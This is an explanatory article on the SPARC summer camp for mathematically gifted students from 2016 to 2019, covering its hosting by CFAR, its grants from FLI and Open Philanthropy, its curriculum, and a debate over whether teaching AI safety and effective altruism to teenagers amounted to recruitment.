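# SPARC under CFAR and Open Philanthropy, 2016–2019

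## What SPARC was and who ran it

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free residential camp in the San Francisco Bay Area for high school students who are exceptionally good at mathematics. It began in 2012. Between 2016 and 2019 it lasted about two weeks and took 30 to 35 students each summer. Its legal and financial host in those years was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, mainly to adults. SPARC's main known funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy hoped that some of the students would take up effective altruism and its concerns, including the risks of advanced AI.

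Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its members give to charities they judge unusually cost-effective, or choose careers on the same basis. Their causes include malaria, factory farming, and threats to humanity's survival, which they call existential risks.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes policy work and technical research on making these systems do what their designers intend (the "alignment" problem). Few people worked on it full time in 2012, but several of SPARC's founders already took it seriously.

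Applied rationality is a set of techniques, taught as practical skills, for forming accurate beliefs and making better decisions. In CFAR's "double crux" exercise, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. CFAR places its work in "the middle ground" between pure research and pure execution.

### The students

Most of the students came from competitive mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), the public page for its first grant to the camp, describes many of them as high scorers among US participants in national or international contests. Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders*, went further, writing that most had won mathematics or computing olympiads, contests in which students work for hours on a handful of very hard problems. Davey's article is a sympathetic source,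 since it is an interview with one of the founders and its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had given SPARC a three-year grant in 2015 from its AI safety programme. The two funders agree, however, on the students' ability.

Evan Chen, a camper in 2013 and 2014 and a counselor in 2015, wrote in *Things SPARC* that applications for the 2016 camp were due on March 1 and required no recommendation letters, and that room and board were free. The camp was usually held at California State University, East Bay, according to the EA Forum's *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition*.

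Besides students with strong Olympiad results, the organisers experimented with admitting excellent writers and original thinkers. Yan Zhang, SPARC's director by 2018, told Davey that these students "bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don’t have". By summer 2019, CFAR was describing SPARC as a camp for college freshmen as well as high school students.

### Founders and staff

Davey names five founders: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, written between the first and second camps, lists Christiano and Steinhardt as the organisers, together with CFAR. It lists Critch and Zhang among the "other instructors", along with Nisan Stiennon, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford. Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

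Critch described SPARC's aims as giving students mathematical tools for thinking about "world-scale decisions", the habit of noticing their own biases, and the social and working skills to join teams that tackle important problems. A later camper wrote in *SPARC applications are now live*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that people around CFAR had started SPARC "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA", and that its focus had since widened. Critch was there in 2012 and the camper was not, but Critch was also writing for possible helpers and donors. The two accounts are compatible if the "important problems" include AI.

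By May 2016 the five had these positions, according to Open Philanthropy:

- Christiano was SPARC's program manager and a doctoral candidate in computer science at UC Berkeley.
- Steinhardt was a graduate student in AI at Stanford, and led the camp's search for corporate sponsors.
- Critch was a cofounder of CFAR and a consultant on its curriculum, and a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety.
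- Salamon was CFAR's executive director and another of its cofounders.
- Zhang was a curriculum consultant at CFAR and a visiting assistant professor of mathematics at UC Berkeley.

SPARC had no full-time staff at this point. Four of the five worked on it unpaid. Salamon's salary was for running CFAR, and Open Philanthropy understood that she gave SPARC little more time than the volunteers did. A handful of researchers with demanding jobs elsewhere were also booking the rooms and handling travel, and the 2016 grant included money for a logistics manager to take over this work.

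Former students filled some of the gaps in staffing. They usually became junior counselors first and then instructors. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reported that two of that summer's instructors had done so. By then, several returning junior counselors were working on the camp year-round.

SPARC first ran in 2012. Davey dates it from that year, Critch calls SPARC 2012 "the first running of the camp", and CFAR called the 2019 camp the eighth in its newsletter. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, which Issa Rice began and Vipul Naik extended, lists a camp every summer from 2012 to 2015, which makes four before the grant. Open Philanthropy, however, wrote in May 2016 that the camp had "existed for three years". It may have been counting completed years, since the first camp had opened three years and nine months earlier. Or it may have left out 2012 as a trial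 run, since that camp, at UC Berkeley, lasted only eight days, compared with thirteen for each of the next three.

### CFAR as host

SPARC had no legal entity of its own, so it relied on fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established nonprofit receives and manages money for a project. A camp needs an organization to accept donations, sign contracts and answer for the accounts, and American donors generally want that organization to be a registered charity. Open Philanthropy therefore named CFAR as the recipient of its grants for SPARC.

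CFAR, SPARC's host, was itself new in 2012. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* gives that year as its founding date and lists Salamon, Critch, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith as its founders. According to Timelines Wiki, it began in July 2011 as a nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation and became the Center for Applied Rationality on July 10, 2012, less than four weeks before the first SPARC. The camp and CFAR developed together and shared people from the start. CFAR's main business was a four-and-a-half-day workshop for adults on "techniques for forming accurate beliefs", settling disagreements and getting things done.

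CFAR did more for SPARC than handle its money, but exactly how much more is unclear. It lent Salamon's time. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, Open Philanthropy's page for a separate 2016 grant, describes CFAR's plan that year to hire someone who would spend half the week on SPARC's logistics and half on CFAR's own operations. CFAR's newsletters refer to SPARC as if it were someone else's camp. The *May Newsletter* of 2018 mentions "lending support and manpower to the project", as in past years, and the August 2019 newsletter mentions support for "the SPARC team".

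At other times CFAR described SPARC as its own. In its newsletter for the second quarter of 2017, CFAR (2017) listed SPARC among the "special workshops" it was planning for the summer, and Open Philanthropy once called the camp "CFAR's". The more modest wording seems more accurate, at least for the early part of the period. In 2016 the program manager and the chief fundraiser were both graduate students with no post at CFAR, and neither took pay for the camp. But Salamon, Critch and Zhang all had positions at CFAR, so CFAR did have an interest in what the camp was doing.

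Open Philanthropy was still funding SPARC through CFAR in 2022. SPARC has since become its own registered nonprofit.

### CFAR's turn to AI safety

On December 3, 2016, four months after that summer's camp, CFAR announced a change of mission. In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) wrote that the organisation cared "a lot about AI Safety efforts in particular". She thought the field lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked people who endorsed the cause. CFAR would therefore work on how people reason, alone and together, "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk".

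Salamon named three groups CFAR was focusing on: graduate students, researchers and managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem; students and others in effective altruism who were choosing careers; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how good thinking happens. The post doesn't mention SPARC or high school students. A teenager with an olympiad medal but no prior interest in AI or effective altruism would not fit well into any of these groups.

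The announcement did not mention SPARC by name or require the camp to change. It also left room for other kinds of programmes. Salamon said that CFAR would keep running some exploratory workshops that did not start from AI safety, and told a commenter that the ordinary workshops would continue, partly because CFAR needed the income. But one line of the mission statement that CFAR put on its website that month could easily apply to SPARC. According to a reader who quoted the line in the LessWrong thread *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, CFAR offers its training to a select few whom it judges to be unusually well placed to do good in the world. Open Philanthropy had described SPARC's students in similar terms in May.

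SPARC's own interest in AI predates this announcement. FLI had made its grant more than a year earlier, and the proposal for that grant had promised classes on AI and its effects on society. The December 2016 announcement changed the declared purpose of CFAR, SPARC's host.

Some of CFAR's supporters disliked the change. One of them, a lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first courses in 2011, argued that if nearly everyone on the staff ranked AI risk first, they would be tempted "to discover, promote, and discuss only those methods of reasoning" that led to the same conclusion. The lawyer was commenting on Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (December 12, 2016), a follow-up that tries to address such worries. In it Salamon promised that CFAR would give participants the information they would want, even where the staff thought it misleading, would put them in touch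 with skilled thinkers whatever their views, and would do nothing that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". Both the lawyer and Salamon had CFAR's workshops in mind, but the worry applies, if anything, more strongly to a camp for teenagers, who have had less practice at noticing when a teacher wants them to reach a particular answer.

### EuroSPARC and ESPR

In the summer of 2016, CFAR piloted a European version of the camp, called EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy funded the pilot and thought it unlikely to go ahead otherwise. The plan was for eight days, with about 20 students and 10 instructors. As at SPARC, the students were mathematically gifted and attended free, with help for travel if they needed it. But the instructors were to be paid for teaching and preparation, and Open Philanthropy described the pilot as "run by CFAR", which gave CFAR a larger role in the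 European camp than in the Californian one.

The following year the camp became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) and roughly doubled in size. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*, which covers a May 2017 grant, describes a two-week camp for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. ESPR's *FAQ* places the 2017 and 2018 camps in the United Kingdom. CFAR again supplied staff, including Luke Raskopf, who had come to CFAR through teaching at ESPR in 2017 and helped organise the 2018 camp as a CFAR employee.

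Sources disagree about how much the two camps differed in purpose. Davey called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk", in contrast to SPARC, while Open Philanthropy's grant page describes a variety of topics, mostly scientific or mathematical. ESPR had its own students and, from 2019, its own management, so facts about one camp are at most weak evidence about the other.

CFAR announced in May 2019 that ESPR would become independent. Jan Kulveit, a CFAR alumnus and a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied existential risks, became its director. ESPR's operations moved to a new legal entity in Czechia. The break was friendly, and a CFAR employee, Elizabeth Garrett, helped on site at the first independent camp that August. Open Philanthropy later funded ESPR directly. SPARC, the older of the two, stayed with CFAR.

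### The calendar, 2016 to 2019

Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki, which took the 2016 and 2017 dates from SPARC's website. The tentative 2018 dates for ESPR come from CFAR's May 2018 newsletter.

| Year | SPARC (California) | European camp |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | August 2–14 | EuroSPARC pilot, eight days in the summer |
| 2017 | August 6–17 | ESPR, United Kingdom |
| 2018 | July 22 to August 2 or 3 (planned) | ESPR, United Kingdom, July 16–29 (tentative) |
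| 2019 | July 24 – August 2 | ESPR, August 13–23 |

The only sources for the 2018 camp are advance notices, which disagree about when it would end. CFAR gave August 2, and Timelines Wiki gives August 3. The camp almost certainly took place, because CFAR called the next one the eighth annual SPARC, a count that must include 2018. The camps were always a little shorter than the two weeks usually given, and they became shorter over time. The 2016 camp lasted thirteen days, including the days of arrival and departure, and the 2019 camp lasted ten.

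## The grants and the reasons the funders gave

Three grants paid for most of SPARC's work from 2016 to 2019. FLI made one in 2015, and Open Philanthropy made two, in May 2016 and January 2018. Both funders published reasons. AI is central to the case for FLI's grant, appears as one example among Open Philanthropy's reasons in 2016, and is absent from its reasons in 2018. Over the same years Open Philanthropy also funded CFAR itself and the European camp, for reasons that are easy to confuse with its reasons for funding SPARC.

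### FLI's grant, 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave SPARC $88,050 over three years, or $29,350 a year. This was a little over 1% of the $6.5 million that the programme distributed among 37 researchers, according to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Most of the other recipients proposed research, such as toy models of AI systems that let their programmers correct them. As a summer camp, SPARC was an unusual recipient, so its organisers had to explain what it would do for AI safety.

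*AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the funders' explanation. They argued that AI's effect on society depends on the people in the field as well as on the state of the technology, so the next generation of AI researchers should be thoughtful and "safety-conscious". Some of those researchers could be found among high school students who compete at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The camp would emphasise AI, the correction of cognitive biases, and the choice of a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's impacts on society.

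The summary states the AI purpose more openly than any other funding document for SPARC. The organisers wrote it for an application to a programme that paid only for work on AI safety, so they had every reason to put that side of the camp first. It is good evidence of what they were willing to promise, but weaker evidence of how much of the camp was about AI or of what they would have written to a funder with other interests.

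Kumar lists two products of the grant: course materials on inference in graphical models (a statistical method used in machine learning) and a paper by Steinhardt and a coauthor on estimating how often a deployed model makes mistakes. Neither indicates whether students went on to consider careers in AI safety.

### Open Philanthropy's first grant, 2016

Open Philanthropy's first grant was $304,000 over two years: $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017. Both figures come from a statement of finances that SPARC prepared for the application. The 2015 camp had cost $90,942. Of this, $53,014 went to accommodation and classrooms, including space for a three-day workshop to prepare the instructors. CFAR staff received $12,000 for teaching, travel cost about the same, and food cost $10,832. SPARC had expected to spend $79,350, and CFAR covered the difference.

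For 2016 SPARC wanted another $76,000:

- $47,500 for half the cost of a full-time logistics manager
- $10,000 for events for former students, such as a winter retreat
- $10,000 for contingencies
- $3,500 for students who needed help with travel
- $3,000 for small expenses that would save staff time or make students happier during the camp
- $2,000 for equipment, mostly audio and video

That made a budget of about $167,000. SPARC asked Open Philanthropy to pay whatever FLI did not, which came to $137,650, almost exactly the 2016 grant. For 2017, Open Philanthropy gave the full $167,000, even though it expected FLI to contribute about $30,000 again. The extra money fits Open Philanthropy's stated wish to give SPARC some cash reserves, since the camp had none.

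Open Philanthropy based its decision "in large part" on its good opinion of several instructors and of the programme as a whole. Contacts who knew the camp had spoken well of it, and the students' records showed that it attracted exceptional people. Some of the instructors also had a strong interest in effective altruism, so Open Philanthropy thought a stronger camp might lead more of the most mathematically talented young Americans to take an interest in it, and through it in "causes we are likely to support". Open Philanthropy was "especially interested" in the possibility that AI risk might be one of the issues students learned about, but did not estimate how likely this was.

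Open Philanthropy also expected that a logistics manager would free the organisers for their other work, some of which it considered important. Christiano and Steinhardt were AI researchers, so the grant could help AI safety even if no student took up the subject.

Open Philanthropy relied mostly on personal impressions. Nick Beckstead, then its program officer for scientific research, talked to SPARC's staff about the programme, its finances and its plans. Open Philanthropy mentions no visit to the camp and no survey of former students. It acknowledges that SPARC's impact was hard to assess because the camp was only a few years old and its students were still in high school.

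The two funders' judgments of SPARC were not independent. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the FLI programme that funded SPARC, and it believed that CFAR's workshops had "played a significant role" in the founding of FLI. The funders may well have been right about SPARC, but they, the host and the camp's organisers belonged to the same small circle and already trusted one another.

### The logistics manager

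The largest new item in the budget was the logistics manager. SPARC's grant would cover half the position, and Open Philanthropy wrote in May 2016 that the other half would come from CFAR's general budget. Open Philanthropy soon paid for that half too, through its separate grant to CFAR. Each half cost $47,500 a year, so the whole position cost $95,000, slightly more than the entire 2015 camp.

The comparison makes the post look more extravagant than it was. The $95,000 covered office space, health insurance and work travel as well as salary, and the manager would spend only half the week on SPARC. And the 2015 camp was cheap largely because most of the people who ran it were unpaid. Even so, SPARC's half of the post came to more than half of what the camp had cost the year before, which is a lot to spend on organising one short event a year. Whether it was worth the money depended on how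 many hours the volunteers had been losing to logistics, and neither SPARC nor Open Philanthropy published that number.

SPARC expected the manager to spend the other half of the week on CFAR's other programmes, particularly those for gifted young people, rather than on the general operations Open Philanthropy had in mind.

Open Philanthropy's main reservation about the SPARC grant was that the new manager would work for CFAR, and it had doubts about CFAR's ability to manage people. Steinhardt had told Open Philanthropy that without a grant, SPARC could not pay for its half of the post and he would have to spend more time looking for corporate sponsors, perhaps without success.

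SPARC worried that if it took Open Philanthropy's money, it would let its existing sources of funding shrink and train an employee it could no longer afford if the grants stopped. It therefore asked for a commitment of several years. Open Philanthropy committed to two years, on the understanding that a third would make no real difference to SPARC's plans.

### Goals and follow-up questions

Open Philanthropy set six goals for the 2016 grant. It wanted the organisers to spend less time on logistics, and SPARC to be better organised, hold more events for former students, have cash in reserve, be able to expand later, and depend less on its main volunteers. It also listed five questions to ask SPARC afterwards. Four were about the logistics manager: who got the job and how that person was doing, who managed them and how well, what SPARC could now do that it couldn't before, and how much time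 the organisers had saved. The other was about corporate fundraising.

None of the goals or questions mentions effective altruism or AI. The closest are the events for former students, which Open Philanthropy thought could increase the camp's effect on the people who attended. Its main hope was that the camp would change what students cared about, but it planned to check whether the office ran better, and even complete answers to all five questions would not have tested that hope. This was still a reasonable way to monitor a two-year grant, since a student of 16 would barely have started university when it ended.

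On its pages for its later grants to SPARC, Open Philanthropy didn't answer any of the five questions. It didn't name a logistics manager or report any hours saved. The only evidence on the goals is partial. By 2019 the junior counselors were working year-round, which suggests that SPARC had come to depend less on its founders, although Zhang was still in charge.

### The renewal, 2018

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $560,000 over two years, 84% more than the first grant. Its one-paragraph explanation repeats the hope that SPARC would broaden the horizons of students with very high potential and make them more aware of effective altruism "and issues important to the effective altruism community". The 2016 version of this sentence also named the risks of advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy left out in 2018.

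The omission doesn't mean much, since short notices leave things out. Open Philanthropy referred readers to the 2016 page for its reasons, so it had not withdrawn them, and AI risk was still among the issues that effective altruists cared about. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, also left out the sentence about AI in the shortened version of Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation on its website.

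The increase in money is harder to explain, because Open Philanthropy published no budget for the renewal and the camp had become neither longer nor larger. Some of the increase may have been for other activities, since Good Ventures' website lists the purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant as "SPARC and related activities". It is not known what the related activities were.

The two grants total $864,000 for four camps, or roughly $6,200 to $7,200 per student with 30 to 35 students a summer. The amount per student rose steeply, from between $4,300 and $5,100 in 2016 and 2017 to between $8,000 and $9,300 in 2018 and 2019. The 2015 camp had cost about $2,600 to $3,000 per student.

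These figures show what Open Philanthropy gave, which is not quite what a place at the camp cost. They include reserves, events for former students and the unexplained related activities, but not FLI's contribution, any corporate sponsorship or the instructors' unpaid work, which would have been expensive to buy.

### The grants to CFAR and to the European camp

Open Philanthropy gave CFAR itself more than twice as much as it gave SPARC. The table lists the grants, all from Open Philanthropy except the one in 2015.

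| Date | For | Amount | AI in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SPARC (from FLI) | $88,050 over three years | AI safety research "a primary consideration" in choosing a career |
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 over two years | One of the issues students might learn about |
| 2016 | CFAR, including $120,000 for EuroSPARC | $1,035,000 over two years | "Talent pipeline" for work on AI risk |
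| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 over two years | Not mentioned |
| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 over two years | Not mentioned |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $1,000,000 over two years | "Talent pipeline" for work on AI risk |

The phrase "talent pipeline", meaning a series of programmes that leads able people into a field of work, appears only in the grants to CFAR. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR was "particularly interested" in building one for work on the risks of advanced AI, a goal Open Philanthropy considered valuable. Its main example was a 2015 summer programme that CFAR had run for MIRI, the AI safety institute where Critch worked. MIRI seemed to have gained some new researchers through the programme. By the time Open Philanthropy published this reasoning, it had finished a review of MIRI and had come to think that finding researchers for MIRI was worth substantially less than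 it had guessed.

Open Philanthropy did not say that it funded SPARC as a talent pipeline for AI safety, though the reasons it gave were similar. Beckstead investigated both of the 2016 grants, and both rested on the hope that talented people would learn about effective altruism and then act on it. The CFAR grant also paid for half of the manager who was to run SPARC's logistics. But CFAR's workshops were for adults, who could change jobs within a year, and Open Philanthropy mentioned "career plan changes" when discussing them. For SPARC, it mentioned only greater awareness.

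Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to CFAR included $120,000 for the EuroSPARC pilot, or about $6,000 per expected student, though this also covered some general support for CFAR. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $340,000 for the pilot's successor, ESPR, or about $4,250 per student per year. It expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", a more direct statement of purpose than anything it wrote about SPARC. After ESPR left CFAR in 2019, Open Philanthropy gave it a further $510,000 over two years, under the heading of building a community focused on global catastrophic risks.

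In 2016 Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations to be "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees", and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years. CFAR's staff reviewed that wording before it went online. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals, thought CFAR had already drawn some talented people into work on AI risk, and believed that a lack of money had contributed to these problems. It also worried that CFAR might mostly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning, whose usefulness to the field was uncertain. This concern applies less to SPARC, whose students knew enough mathematics to learn machine learning quickly if they wanted to.

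CFAR had set itself milestones, including better accounts, regular reports to supporters, and published figures on how many of its alumni had changed their plans. Open Philanthropy concluded in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". This is the closest published evidence on whether CFAR could manage SPARC's new employee, but it concerns CFAR as a whole. Open Philanthropy said it would judge the new grant mainly by CFAR's evidence of improved careers. It set no such test for the SPARC renewal of the same month.

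### SPARC's money since 2019

Open Philanthropy's support for CFAR ended before its support for SPARC. CFAR reported that Open Philanthropy had given it about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019 and had then decided not to continue general support. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a last $375,000 in 2020. It called this an "exit grant", a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other funders.

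SPARC's largest grant came two years later. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* records $700,000 over two years, awarded in August 2022 and still paid through CFAR. Open Philanthropy thought the camp could encourage students to pursue projects and ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Evidently Open Philanthropy was still interested in funding the camp CFAR hosted, though it had lost interest in funding CFAR itself.

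SPARC also received an exit grant in August 2024. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* lists the amount as $180,000 and gives no reason for ending the funding. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", but it is unclear whether SPARC fell within one of them.

This time the money went directly to SPARC. Civic Intelligence's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition Inc*, which presents data from the camp's first tax return, shows that SPARC incorporated in July 2024 and obtained its own charitable status. It received exactly $180,000 during the rest of that year, almost certainly the exit grant, and had spent none of it by the end of December. Its president, Zhang, and its two other officers took no pay.

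By 2026 SPARC was raising money from the public on the funding site Manifund, where it put the cost of a camp at $100,000 to $150,000 for about 30 students, or roughly $3,300 to $5,000 per student. Open Philanthropy had given $280,000 a year in 2018 and 2019, and $350,000 a year from 2022. Either the camp had become much cheaper to run, or those grants had paid for much besides the camp.

SPARC already had $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, enough to cover most, and possibly all, of a year's costs. It wanted the additional money for students' own projects, and said it would rather not have the trading firms as its only sponsors. Its staff and guest speakers included people from such firms and from AI safety organisations.

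## What was taught, and the dispute over recruiting students

SPARC's organisers built the first curriculum from a list of things they wished they had known in high school, along with classes borrowed from CFAR's workshops. They looked for common themes only later. One organiser settled on statistics, programming and life skills, and thought very mathematical people need all three to apply their abilities to problems that aren't already stated mathematically. AI and effective altruism were not among the themes, though both could fit under them. By 2016 the camp had classes on both, and the main dispute about SPARC and its European sister camp is whether teaching these subjects to teenagers amounted to recruitment.

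### Chen's account, 2013 to 2015

Chen wrote the most detailed account by a camper, which describes the camp just before Open Philanthropy's first grant. He wrote that SPARC looked like a mathematics or computer science camp on paper, but that the instructors wanted to teach things students could use in their lives. Besides technical classes, there were classes on posture, "aversion factoring" and expanding one's comfort zone, for which Chen learned to climb trees.

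Aversion factoring is a technique for dealing with something you think you should do but keep avoiding. Chen's example is exercise. A student breaks the reluctance into parts instead of trying to summon more willpower. Perhaps the gym is a long walk away and the student hates looking clumsy in front of strangers. The student then looks for a remedy for each part. Exercising at home would deal with both. Some parts may be good reasons not to exercise, such as a sore knee, and the student should respect those. If the reluctance remains, the student has probably missed a part.

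Bayes' theorem is a rule for how far to change a belief when new evidence comes in. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that a friend is angry with them, and the friend then leaves a message unanswered for a day. Suppose also that an angry friend would do this 60% of the time, and a friend who wasn't angry 20% of the time. In 100 such cases, the friend is angry in 20 and silent in 12 of those. The friend is not angry in the other 80, and silent in 16 of those. Anger explains 12 of the 28 silences, so the student should now put the chance that the friend is angry at about 43%, which is higher than before but still less than half. People often make mistakes here because they forget to ask how likely the silence would be if nothing were the matter.

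Chen also learned to distinguish 90% confidence from 70%, and to apply game theory to everyday life. He came to see high college tuition as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. He estimated that SPARC had given him perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used. It also made him more willing to take unusual paths, such as more or less dropping out of high school to train for the International Mathematical Olympiad. He did not mention AI or effective altruism among the things he had learned.

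In March 2018 Chen added a warning to the top of his page that his description now seemed much less accurate to him. This was partly because his views and values had changed and partly because SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since he was a counselor in 2015. He didn't say what the new direction was.

### AI and effective altruism in 2016 and 2017

Two months later Davey published his interview with Zhang, which gives the best picture of the curriculum in the first half of the period. Across the 2016 and 2017 camps, SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risks. Davey named six of them:

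| Class | Teacher |
|---|---|
| "Machine Learning" | Jacob Steinhardt |
| "Tensorflow" | Jacob Steinhardt |
| "Optimization" | John Schulman, a cofounder of the AI company OpenAI |
| "Irresponsible Futurism" | Paul Christiano |
| "Effective Do-Gooding" | Paul Christiano |
| "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization" | Michael Webb |

Ten classes over two camps is only about five a summer, and SPARC didn't publish how many classes it held in total, so their share is unknown. Half of the six are technical subjects that any good computing camp might offer. (TensorFlow is Google's software for building machine learning systems.) One is evidently about effective altruism and one about the effects of AI on society.

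The choice of teachers may have mattered more than the class titles. Steinhardt, Christiano, Schulman and three colleagues had just written a widely read paper on practical problems in AI safety. A student who attended a class on optimization only for the mathematics would still meet someone who took the risks of AI seriously, and could ask about those risks over dinner.

The guest speakers came from universities and from organisations including OpenAI, Dropbox, Quora and Open Philanthropy, the camp's main funder. Davey didn't record what Open Philanthropy's speaker talked about. He described only one talk, by a Dropbox engineer, about mistakes that mathematical people make later in life.

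Zhang taught classes on social skills and on signalling (what people reveal about themselves through their behaviour), and sometimes led improvisation games. He thought more mathematics was rarely what these students needed most. Many of them struggled to get on with people or argue productively, as the instructors had at that age.

Zhang told Davey that there were many conversations about effective altruism but "we don’t push the students to become EA". Davey wrote the same about careers in AI. Zhang said SPARC's official aim was to produce leaders in whatever field the students chose, including medicine and law.

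A change in 2017 gives this claim some support. SPARC made half of all classes optional at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former camper who had joined the staff, so a student with no interest in AI could presumably skip some of the classes on it. The rooms stayed full. Davey thought this was because students liked the camp's culture, but they may also have come because they didn't want to miss what everyone else was attending.

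The classes were only part of the influence on students. The founders believed that conversations after class often did more than the classes, and built one-to-one time and group discussions into the programme. Chen, too, thought that the peer group mattered more than people realised. Students can be influenced by the company of older people they admire, even if instructors avoid pushing anything in the classroom. *The road you might want to take*, an EA Forum post about two other programmes for teenagers, Leaf and Non-Trivial, describes how this can happen. Its author encountered effective altruism while struggling to imagine life after school, and found the idea of a community doing something important very hard to resist.

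### Did the AI content grow?

Chen listed nothing about AI for 2013 to 2015, while Davey counted more than ten classes on it for 2016 and 2017. Chen said that the camp had changed direction in between, which could explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Chen was recording what he remembered, and he warned that each student took away whatever mattered most to them. Davey was writing for FLI, which had paid SPARC to teach about AI, so he had a reason to pick out those classes.

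However, SPARC's teaching objectives included the basis for its later AI and effective altruism classes from the start. When planning the 2013 camp, Critch expected to keep the main teaching objectives of 2012. His examples included basic machine learning methods, the efficiency of charities, the riskiness of public policies and the biases that affect people's choice of career.

Some growth in AI content is still likely, though its size is unknown. Google released TensorFlow only in November 2015, so at least that class was new in 2016 or 2017, although it may have replaced another programming class. The grant application that Kumar reproduced promised two classes on AI's effects on society, which the organisers would have had to add if the camp did not already have them. Chen's note could also refer to changes unrelated to AI, since by 2018 SPARC was admitting writers, making classes optional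 and giving more attention to social skills. Complete timetables from, say, 2014 and 2017 would show how much the AI classes increased, but not whether students and staff talked about AI more outside them.

No camper from 2016 to 2019 seems to have published an account as detailed as Chen's, so the main sources for those years are staff and funders. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2018, it described the curriculum only as "broad-ranging".

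SPARC's long-term direction is clearer from its 2026 fundraising appeal, which listed four skills that it emphasised: estimation, causal inference, agency and "AI literacy (more safety oriented)". Its AI safety classes had teachers who had worked at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, and BlueDot, which runs courses on the subject. But the camp also taught topology, type theory and financial markets, and the appeal did not mention effective altruism.

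### The argument over ESPR 2017

The frankest account of what staff hoped to achieve comes from Owen Shen, who worked at the European camp. He was a participant at EuroSPARC in 2016 and joined the staff of ESPR the next year, when he handled part of the admissions and worked as a counselor. Afterwards he published a long review on LessWrong of what had gone wrong. He had originally wanted ESPR to produce people who would work on the problems that mattered to effective altruists and to the rationality community, the loose network of people around LessWrong and CFAR. He was glad that EuroSPARC had drawn him further into both communities.

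Other staff wanted something more playful, in which students could explore many ideas without having particular ones pushed on them. ESPR's mission statement was vague enough for both camps to support, so the disagreement came out only once the students had arrived. Shen recalled the resulting mixture of classes, on machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing, and complained that such variety made it hard for students to tell which ideas were important.

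Shen also reconstructed an argument for choosing olympiad students: people at the top of their fields will make most of the important discoveries, so a good future depends on the cleverest people having good ethics. He didn't think anyone had explicitly based admissions on this argument, but he believed the idea was present in some form. By the time he wrote the review, his own aim for ESPR had shifted to getting more people to think altruistically, and he regarded effectiveness and rationality as welcome extras.

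This alarmed one reader, who replied at length. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Students give up part of their summer because a "program on rationality" promises to help them think more clearly, and the camp owes them that.
2. Staff may hope that students will also become more altruistic. This does no harm as long as it remains a hope.
3. If it becomes the purpose of the camp, the staff have brought the students there under false pretences in order to change their values.
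4. The merits of effective altruism are beside the point. The reader liked the movement and wanted it to have more members. But a camp that can become a recruitment drive for effective altruism could just as easily become one for the Catholic Church, given different staff.
5. The approach would also fail on its own terms. Staff who objected would leave, students who wanted to learn would stay away, and before long the camp would attract mostly people who already agreed with it.

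The reader, once a Christian, had helped run children's holidays for a religious organisation. The children were taught things like computer programming, along with some religion, and many of the team thought the real point was to make converts. The reader had been uncomfortable with this at the time and felt the same about ESPR.

The comparison is too kind to ESPR in one respect, because parents could guess from the word "Scripture" in the Christian organisation's name that religion would be included, while nothing in the name of a rationality camp suggests a movement with views on charity and careers. It is also too harsh, because comparing what different charities achieve for the same money is a fair exercise in applied rationality, while prayer has no such connection with computer programming.

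Shen first answered that the hopes were his own, not those of CFAR or ESPR. He said colleagues had worried about forcing ideas on students, and because of their resistance the camp had mostly delivered what it advertised. He conceded that some sessions did push an agenda, such as those by two guest speakers on effective altruism and existential risk. He said he hadn't tried very hard to sell anything himself, because he had been too busy running the camp and had mainly wanted the students to enjoy it. He used the colder language about impact later, when he assessed the results.

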